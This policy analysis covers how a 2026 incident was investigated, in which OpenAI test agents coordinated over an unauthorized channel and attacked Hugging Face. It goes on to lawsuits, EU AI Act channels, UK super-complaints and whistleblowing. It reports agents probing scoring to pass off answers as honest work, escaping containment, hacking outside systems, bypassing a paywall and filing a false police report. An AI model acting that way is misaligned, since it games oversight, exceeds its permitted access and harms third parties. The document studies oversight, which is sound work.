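OpenAI said on July 29 that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research were examining how its models had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published a 91-page report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI.

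The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI hadn't authorized, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honest work. This corrected a common explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that the agents were trying to get the answers.

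The inquiry quickly produced useful new information, but OpenAI influenced what the investigators could examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give their scope as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May and OpenAI's response after July 19, so the inquiry couldn't judge whether managers had ignored a danger they knew about.

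METR has since called for companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. It has also documented 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Unless a law backs them, outside researchers can investigate only with the company's permission. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators.

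### What prompted the official investigations

A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI even before the attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that they had requested information on a wide range of topics. The steps after that mostly concern the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Official step | Known prompt |
|---|---|---|
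| By August 4 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | The attack |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena | The attack, after the joint letter |
| Early September | News of California's formal investigation | The attack |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena | The same investigation |
| September 30 | Press reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Not public |
| November 16 | California sues | The attack, later incidents and OpenAI's answers to subpoenas |

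Whitford (2026) reports in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* that all fifteen officials who signed the August letter were Republicans. They told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely. Alabama, one of the fifteen states represented, then subpoenaed documents under its consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) presents the subpoena as a response to the attack. The subpoena came two days before the reports by OpenAI and the outside researchers, so those reports can't have prompted it.

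What prompted California's investigation is less clear. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing an article in Politico, quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". News of the formal investigation came within two weeks of the August reports, which revealed the missed warnings. The reports may have persuaded Bonta to go further, or he may already have decided to. The public statements don't show which, or whether the Midas Project's complaints played any part.

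Even less is known about the federal inquiry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes press reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. By then journalists had also reported that OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. Any of this could have influenced the Commission.

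How OpenAI classified incidents affected what investigators could learn from the news. The company promptly announced the Hugging Face attack but not some activity on a wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI later explained that the attack had gone through its ordinary process for security breaches, whereas it saw the wiki activity as another example of a problem it had already described in its research. A developer can classify incidents this way in good faith and still leave the public unaware of one that a regulator would want to examine.

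Bonta also had reason to take an interest because he and Delaware's attorney general had allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 in exchange for 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they make safety and security decisions. Another lets a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the nonprofit might lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly, and urged the two attorneys general to watch closely. An agreement like this gives a state grounds to ask about a dangerous practice even if the practice breaks no AI law.

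It also gave Bonta a possible conflict of interest. If the safeguards he negotiated had failed, a thorough investigation might embarrass him. Some nuclear petitioners had the same worry about the NRC staff who judged their petitions. Any conflict he felt didn't stop Bonta from later suing OpenAI. Other states also reduce this risk. Alabama's attorney general didn't need to wait for California's and served his subpoena more than five weeks earlier.

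### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the state's lawsuit in San Francisco on November 16, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case because the unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it to enforce other laws. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to end the danger, which would matter more than a fine if OpenAI is still running unsafe tests.

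OpenAI agrees with some of the state's central facts. It has publicly reported that its agents got around their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, that other outside services were affected, and that it missed early signs. The state goes much further, alleging that OpenAI knew its testing environment was flawed, misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

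The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, official questioning revealed a number that could change how people see the July attack. But the complaint's opening pages don't define a loss of control, so the incidents could range from another break-in to an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. The state says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of.

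According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning. If the state has described OpenAI's answers fairly, three invited researchers got far better evidence in six days than a state with subpoena power did in the nearly seven weeks after September 30. The researchers had a narrow assignment and no power to punish anyone, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to cooperate. Now that the state has sued, it can demand the missing records as evidence and ask a judge to penalize OpenAI if the company withholds them.

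## The nonprofit lawsuit to stop five AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit from building more powerful AI. They sued under the same unfair competition law as California and didn't need the Attorney General's permission. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

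### The practices and the order

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
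- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No American statute forbids companies from building superintelligence. Hacking is a crime, but the laws against it usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent acts on its own. The nonprofits also rely on the older law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers public health or interferes with many people's use of their property. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable under that law for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But local governments brought that case, and the paint was already in homes. Courts are more reluctant to stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet.

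*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the order the nonprofits want. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems of November 12, 2026, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable AI. The companies could presumably keep selling the products they already had.

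Both prohibitions would be hard to apply. Suppose Google finished a model that wrote better code than its predecessor and was also better at refusing to help with pathogens. The new model might be safer, but the order would forbid it. A judge would also have to distinguish an engineer who asks a model to write part of an experiment from a model that decides which experiments to run.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving the lawsuit, so the first formal responses weren't due until mid-December.

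### The companies' own warnings

The nonprofits are outsiders, and they base much of their case on public statements by the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and cites a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Another source is a document that Anthropic filed for investors two days before the lawsuit, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

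Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. But a remark by Anthropic's chief executive proves little about Meta, and some of the quotations are weak evidence. For example, the nonprofits quote Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American article by a man who sued to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii, dates the remark to June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, and concedes that Altman was probably joking.

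Anthropic's filing is better evidence because the company is legally responsible for its accuracy, but companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Amodei's 25 percent is a guess about the whole future of AI, which depends partly on developers that nobody has sued. A judge would need to know how much of that risk a freeze at these five companies would remove.

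The nonprofits also cite specific incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and one gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia. These incidents probably help the nonprofits more than the predictions do, because a judge can establish what happened. But they don't show that Google or Meta needs to be stopped. The nonprofits took them from press reports, so the lawsuit didn't uncover them.

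Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the nonprofits are too quick to assume that developers can't control AI systems they don't fully understand. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them perfectly. The criticism is fair, but regulators have to approve an aircraft or a medicine before the public can use it.

### How voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law

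Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a violation of almost any other law can count as unfair competition. Courts can also issue orders against future conduct. In *People v. Hyundai*, a separate case brought by the California Attorney General, the state cites its power to stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can ask for the same kind of order and recover money the defendant took from them, but they can't get damages or penalties.

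Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public without having been harmed. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court let a company named Stop Youth Addiction, which hadn't lost anything itself, sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to children.

Other plaintiffs used the law to extract money. In the early 2000s the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, sued many car repair shops and restaurants, often over trivial violations, and pressed them to settle for less than it would cost to fight. The state Attorney General sued the firm, and its lawyers gave up their licenses in 2003.

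The next year about 59 percent of California voters approved Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition." This requirement doesn't apply to public prosecutors or to private enforcers of Proposition 65, a separate statute.

The California Supreme Court has since read the requirement fairly generously, and the loss can be very small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), it let people who had bought locks allegedly mislabeled "Made in U.S.A." sue because they said they wouldn't have bought them without the label, even though the locks worked.

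Nonprofits that oppose a practice have rarely bought anything because of it, but *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gave them another way to qualify to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had allegedly threatened doctors who sent patients to out-of-network providers. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping doctors deal with it. The court held that this time could count as lost money or property because the association was paying staff who would otherwise have done other work.

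The court required the organization to have a genuine, preexisting mission that the unfair practice threatens, and to have spent the money responding to that threat. Spending on the lawsuit or on preparing it doesn't count, because otherwise any group could qualify by hiring a lawyer, as the Trevor firm's clients did.

### What the nonprofits say they lost

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the acute harms that each company's models threaten. This claim closely follows *Aetna*. At the start of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual claims are true, so the nonprofits have a good chance of getting past the first challenge to their standing if they describe the work in enough detail.

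The nonprofits will find it harder to prove their losses. Public Citizen has a long record of consumer advocacy, and its *Big Tech’s Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigatio* called for civil and criminal investigations after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Staff time spent on that response might count as a loss caused by OpenAI, but not by Google. The nonprofits need to connect some spending to each of the five developers.

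The Alliance for Secure AI has a different problem. Its purpose is to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, so the companies can argue that it was only doing its normal work. Evidence of a project, with a budget and dates, that the Alliance had planned and then dropped would help.

The losses also have to match the practices the nonprofits want stopped. If Heat Initiative put off one campaign so it could warn parents about chatbots, it lost money because of products that already exist, which is a weak basis for stopping a future superintelligence. The hacking incidents are a slightly better basis, since the nonprofits can say they responded to a failure of control that more capable models would make worse.

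The companies' best argument on standing may come from the US Supreme Court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), groups of doctors who opposed an abortion drug argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying its risks and campaigning against it. The Court held that an organization can't "spend its way into standing" like this. The ruling governs federal courts, but Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and the companies could argue that its meaning in California should narrow too. A San Francisco trial judge still has to follow *Aetna*, so this argument would probably matter only on appeal.

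At $60 an hour, the medical association's 250 hours would have cost $15,000. If the nonprofits can prove a similar loss, they can ask a court for an order affecting investments worth many billions. The size of the loss determines only who may sue. The court would decide separately whether to grant the order, and the nonprofits are much more likely to lose on that question.

### Whether a judge should decide

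The best reason to allow such suits is that public officials might not act, whereas a judge has to rule on the nonprofits' claim. Claims Journal notes that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China.

That advantage is smaller than it was a year ago, because several states have sued OpenAI over harm to users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of contributing to mass shootings and suicides. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October and want the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. State officials don't have to prove that they lost money, and the orders they want would let OpenAI continue if it met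 the conditions. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' order would come closer to that than the states' orders, because it would bind five developers.

In September a lawsuit accused four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court order could also let developers slow down without such an agreement, but a company that had fallen behind might quietly welcome an order that halted its rivals' work.

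The main objection is that one judge would set technical policy for an industry. California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition case when another body is better suited to the question. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court agreed that a judge should not work out staffing levels at nursing homes, because the state health department already regulated them. The companies could also point to California's AI safety law, in which the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to require published safety policies and incident reports, not a ban.

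The *Alvarado* comparison is imperfect because no agency licenses frontier models. If the judge left the matter to regulators, none would have the power to stop a training run. Federal Trade Commission investigators demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, but the agency had announced no findings when the nonprofits sued. Without a regulator's findings, the judge would have to rely on paid experts from each side.

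The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that some lawyers doubted such suits could work even before this one. The nonprofits' claim isn't frivolous, since OpenAI admits the July attack and several other intrusions. But a complete freeze looks unlikely. A judge who agreed that the companies had created a nuisance could order something narrower, such as independent tests before each release.

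### What records the court could order

The nonprofits might do more good by obtaining records than by winning the freeze. The companies will probably begin by arguing that the claim fails legally even if every alleged fact is true, which the judge would decide from the complaint, without hearing evidence. California lets plaintiffs demand documents starting ten days after they serve the lawsuit, but the companies can ask the judge to postpone this until the case survives that challenge. In a case this large, the judge may well agree.

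If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, the companies will have to defend themselves sooner. Company staff would probably submit sworn statements about planned training runs and safeguards. The judge would compare the harm to each side and estimate who was likely to win. A plaintiff who gets such an order normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Nonprofits could hardly afford to cover the losses of five of the richest AI developers, unless the judge set the security very low.

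The most useful evidence would come from discovery, the stage in which each side can demand information from the other. The nonprofits could ask for test results on biological weapons and hacking, records of every loss of control, and plans to automate research. They could also question engineers under oath, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't excuse them from answering. OpenAI would struggle to argue that its agents' transcripts were too sensitive for any outsider, because it has already shared many of them with METR and Redwood.

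California's rules also let a party ask to test or sample electronic information, so the nonprofits' expert could ask to run her own tests on an unreleased model. The company would object that this risked leaking its secrets, and the judge might require her to work on the company's premises. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert to investigate and report, much as India's Supreme Court sent commissioners to the quarries.

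The companies can also demand the nonprofits' budgets, timesheets and emails about when they decided to sue. If those records show that most of the diverted money went into preparing the lawsuit, the nonprofits could lose their standing.

Much of what the nonprofits obtained would stay secret, at least at first. Judges routinely limit who may see trade secrets, and the five defendants will want to hide theirs from one another. A lawyer for Public Citizen could learn that a model had helped design a pathogen but be forbidden to tell anyone outside the case. The nonprofits should ask the judge early for permission to pass evidence of serious danger to the Attorney General, who could act on it without waiting for the trial.

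A judge would decide the case without a jury. The exhibits would normally become public unless the judge sealed them, and sealing anything that could help an attacker would be sensible. If the nonprofits won even a narrow order, the judge could require regular reports from the companies or appoint a monitor to inspect their work.

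## Complaints, expert alerts and whistleblower reports in the European Union

Anyone can complain about a breach of the EU's AI Act without having lost anything, whereas the nonprofits suing in California must prove that AI developers cost them money or property. The authority that receives an EU complaint doesn't have to investigate it.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys and machinery, enforce many of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, for example software that ranks job applicants. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

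### Complaints from the public and from business customers

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organization complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to give reasons for a refusal, so a complainant is entitled to less than someone who petitions the US nuclear regulator.

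It is also poorly suited to frontier developers. Suppose a student in Madrid notices that a developer has left a promised test out of its safety report. The Spanish authority can't enforce the rules on models, though it can ask the Commission to act where that would help with its own work. The student could write to the AI Office, but her letter would have no special status. If the Commission ignored it, she could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticize bad administration but can't order an investigation of a developer.

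She would be in a somewhat better position if her complaint were about ChatGPT itself. When one company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product, and arguably the same duty to take complaints into account.

Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model, a separate right to complain to the AI Office. A complaint must give a contact point for the model's developer, the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. These companies can know things that the public doesn't. For example, a firm that sells software to hospitals might find that an updated model ignores its instructions, and that the developer won't supply the technical documents the Act requires. But the firm may keep quiet if it can't easily switch to another model.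 A firm that also trains its own models has an incentive to complain about a competitor, as drug companies do when they petition against generics.

### The scientific panel

Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the experts have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to allege a breach, so it can also report risks from models that comply with the law.

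The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

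An alert must give a contact point for the developer, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a majority of the members to approve the alert, which means 31 votes on the current panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, starting when it has all the information it has asked for.

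An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Under the binding article, however, the Commission "may" act on an alert, and the AI Office can close it. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel, but not when it closes an alert. The office must tell the member states' representatives before it acts on an alert, but not when it decides against acting. It could therefore close an unwelcome alert without the public or most governments hearing of it.

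The vote may also be hard to win when a danger is new, there is little evidence and experts disagree. If 25 of the 60 members were worried about a model, they couldn't issue an alert. They could ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, which needs the support of only 20 members. But the request has to come from a member who is already leading a task for the panel.

### Who sits on the panel

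The Commission appointed the 60 members in June 2026. It publishes their names and declarations of interest, and says most work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents at the company's offices. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group may have more than three.

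During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The AI Office can dismiss members who break these rules.

Panel members may have previously worked for AI companies, and two of them, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. This seems sensible, because a panel without such people would know less about how developers test their models. The ban on employment covers AI companies but not groups that campaign for stricter enforcement. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has led The Future Society, one of the organizations behind a November open letter calling on the Commission to use its powers fully. His declaration is public, so readers can judge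 whether this connection matters.

The Commission has more obvious influence over the panel than companies or campaigners do. It picks the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and helps run the secretariat. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who drafts an alert on her own initiative is not paid for that work.

No alert appears to have become public. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's meeting on November 23, mentions none. The panel could have sent one confidentially, because the regulation doesn't specifically list alerts among the things that must be published.

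### The whistleblower tool and its late protection

On November 24, 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool for insiders to report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. Staff can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox without learning who the informant is. This makes the tool more useful than an ordinary anonymous form, because investigators can test a claim by asking for details.

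EU whistleblower protection didn't cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If an employer fires someone after she reports, the employer must prove it had another reason. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

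The OpenAI employees who saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May could have used the tool, but the Directive did not yet cover the AI Act. That coverage began three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Even now, the Directive may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, and she would need a European court with authority over her employer.

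The Directive protects people who report breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but it does not cover every report of danger. The EU also pays whistleblowers no reward, so a well-paid engineer still has a strong financial reason to stay silent.

### The Commission's powers and staff

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can use these powers without first receiving a complaint or an alert.

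Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's AI safety law allows $1 million per violation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". A developer could therefore be punished for hiding test results even if the tests were adequate.

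The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some US nuclear regulators have worked 150 hours on a single petition. If each complaint to the AI Office took that much work, 40 people working 1,600 hours a year on complaints alone could answer about 430 a year.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

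The Commission's first inquiries under these powers followed incidents that the companies had disclosed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing had reached the internet and attacked three organizations. On July 31, two days before the powers took effect, officials said they were already in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

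The Commission first used the powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports the requests and links to an earlier Euractiv story that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. If that story is correct, a company's own report was among the first things the Commission received under the Act.

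OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 and then contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

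Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In none of these accounts did a public complaint, a downstream company, an alert or a whistleblower prompt the inquiries. So far there is no public evidence that these channels have improved detection. It is too early to call them useless, though, because most were only months old and a confidential report could have played an undisclosed part. The panel seems to have helped more by suggesting questions, which didn't require an alert, than by raising an alarm.

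### Whether the AI Act covers tests that go wrong

Even if the Commission knows about the attacks, it may be unable to punish them. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents, since the agents were being tested when they escaped.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could help the Commission, because an agent that breaks into a working company is acting in the real world. OpenAI could answer that this exclusion applies only to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that it had planned to keep its agents inside. That reading seems more natural, but it would treat a company that lets a test escape by accident more leniently than one that openly runs a trial with customers.

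A stronger argument is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter expressed a similar view to Stanciuc, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

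It may also matter which models took part. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models broke out, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale, an exemption for work before release would not clearly cover it. The Commission would have a harder case over the second model, which was an internal research model. A court may have to decide, and until then a whistleblower can't be sure that the failed test she wants to report is a breach.

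### Britain's super-complaints

The EU's panel reports to the same institution that appoints it. Britain, by contrast, lets approved outside groups require a regulator to reply publicly. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by the government can send a "super-complaint" about any feature of a market that appears to harm consumers significantly. The competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, stating what it will do, if anything. Parliament later created similar rights to complain to financial and payments regulators.

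Designated bodies include Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debts and other problems; Which?, which tests products for its subscribers; and the Campaign for Real Ale (CAMRA), which represents beer drinkers. They have used the power sparingly, about once a year or less. Some of the better-known complaints were these:

| Complainant and subject | Sent | Answered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
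| Citizens Advice on insurance sold with loans | September 2005 | December 2005 | Market study, later a full inquiry |
| CAMRA on pubs tied to one beer supplier | July 2009 | October 2009 | No action |
| Which? on misleading supermarket offers | April 2015 | July 2015 | Some problems, but not across the industry |
| Which? on bank transfer fraud | September 2016 | December 2016 | Banks should do more |
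| Citizens Advice on higher prices for loyal customers | September 2018 | December 2018 | Recommended reforms |
| Liberty and Southall Black Sisters on police sharing crime victims' data with immigration officials | December 2018 | December 2020 | Recommended limits on sharing |

The last complaint went to the police inspectorate under a separate law, which sets no 90-day deadline for a full response, and it took two years. The issues differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the deadline is a large part of why the other complaints were handled faster.

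A complaint can get a quick reply and still take years to produce a remedy. Which? complained in 2016 that banks left fraud victims to bear their losses, and the rule making banks reimburse most of them took effect only in October 2024. The insurance complaint had the best-known result, with banks eventually paying customers about £38 billion for insurance they had sold improperly. That wasn't all due to Citizens Advice, since the financial regulator was already examining these sales in 2005 and most of the compensation followed later rules and a court case.

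After the competition authority refused to act on CAMRA's complaint, CAMRA challenged the decision before a specialist tribunal, and the authority agreed to consult the public and reconsider. It reached the same conclusion in 2010, but it had to defend its reasons. Most people don't get that much from an American agency that declines to act.

### What trusted complainants cost

None of these super-complaints was frivolous, even where the regulator disagreed, probably because the groups have reputations to lose and staff who check the evidence first. If an AI regulator approved a few competent organizations, it could expect similarly serious complaints and could realistically promise each organization a reasoned answer.

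Although this saves the regulator work, it lets the approved groups decide which dangers the regulator must address. Suppose the public sends 1,000 complaints a year, of which 10 describe a real danger, while approved groups send 10, of which five do. If the regulator answered only the groups, half of the complaints it handled would describe a real danger, compared with 1 percent of the public's. But if the groups' five dangers were among the public's 10, the regulator would never look at the other five.

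Capture could also be harder to notice in a small group. METR and similar organizations depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and an organization that complained too often might lose that access. A few donors fund much of the independent research on AI safety, and the groups they fund may share blind spots. Governments also have leverage over the groups they designate. Britain designated two official consumer watchdogs, Energywatch and Postwatch, then abolished both in a 2008 reorganization.

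Trusted complainants therefore work best alongside a channel open to everyone. Complaints from trusted groups should be guaranteed a full answer, and all others at least a screening. The AI Act already provides both channels, but the AI Office does not have to publish an explanation for the public or its own panel when it decides not to act. Requiring it to publish one when it closes an alert, with dangerous details removed, would be a small burden because alerts are likely to be rare.

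Choosing which groups can complain could also be less political. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, an organization can bring a super-complaint to Ofcom, the communications regulator, if it meets criteria set in regulations, including that it represents users or the public. Under a similar rule, a government that disliked a critic would have to show that the critic failed to meet the criteria, instead of leaving it off a list.

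## AI company insiders who raised concerns, and whether rewards would help

Neither California nor the EU pays people who report dangers at AI companies. Some insiders have spoken up anyway since 2024, mostly to their managers or the public and rarely to a regulator.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, even using facts that were already public. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that OpenAI apologized after the agreements became news and promised to drop the terms from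 future contracts.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the employees feared weren't regulated. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, credit the letter with ending the exit agreements. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press, which fits the dates better, since OpenAI had already apologized in May.

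The month after the public letter, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. Wilson and colleagues report that the complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. They also find it unclear whether OpenAI's statement that it doesn't prohibit disclosures to law enforcement includes a promise not to punish anyone who makes one.

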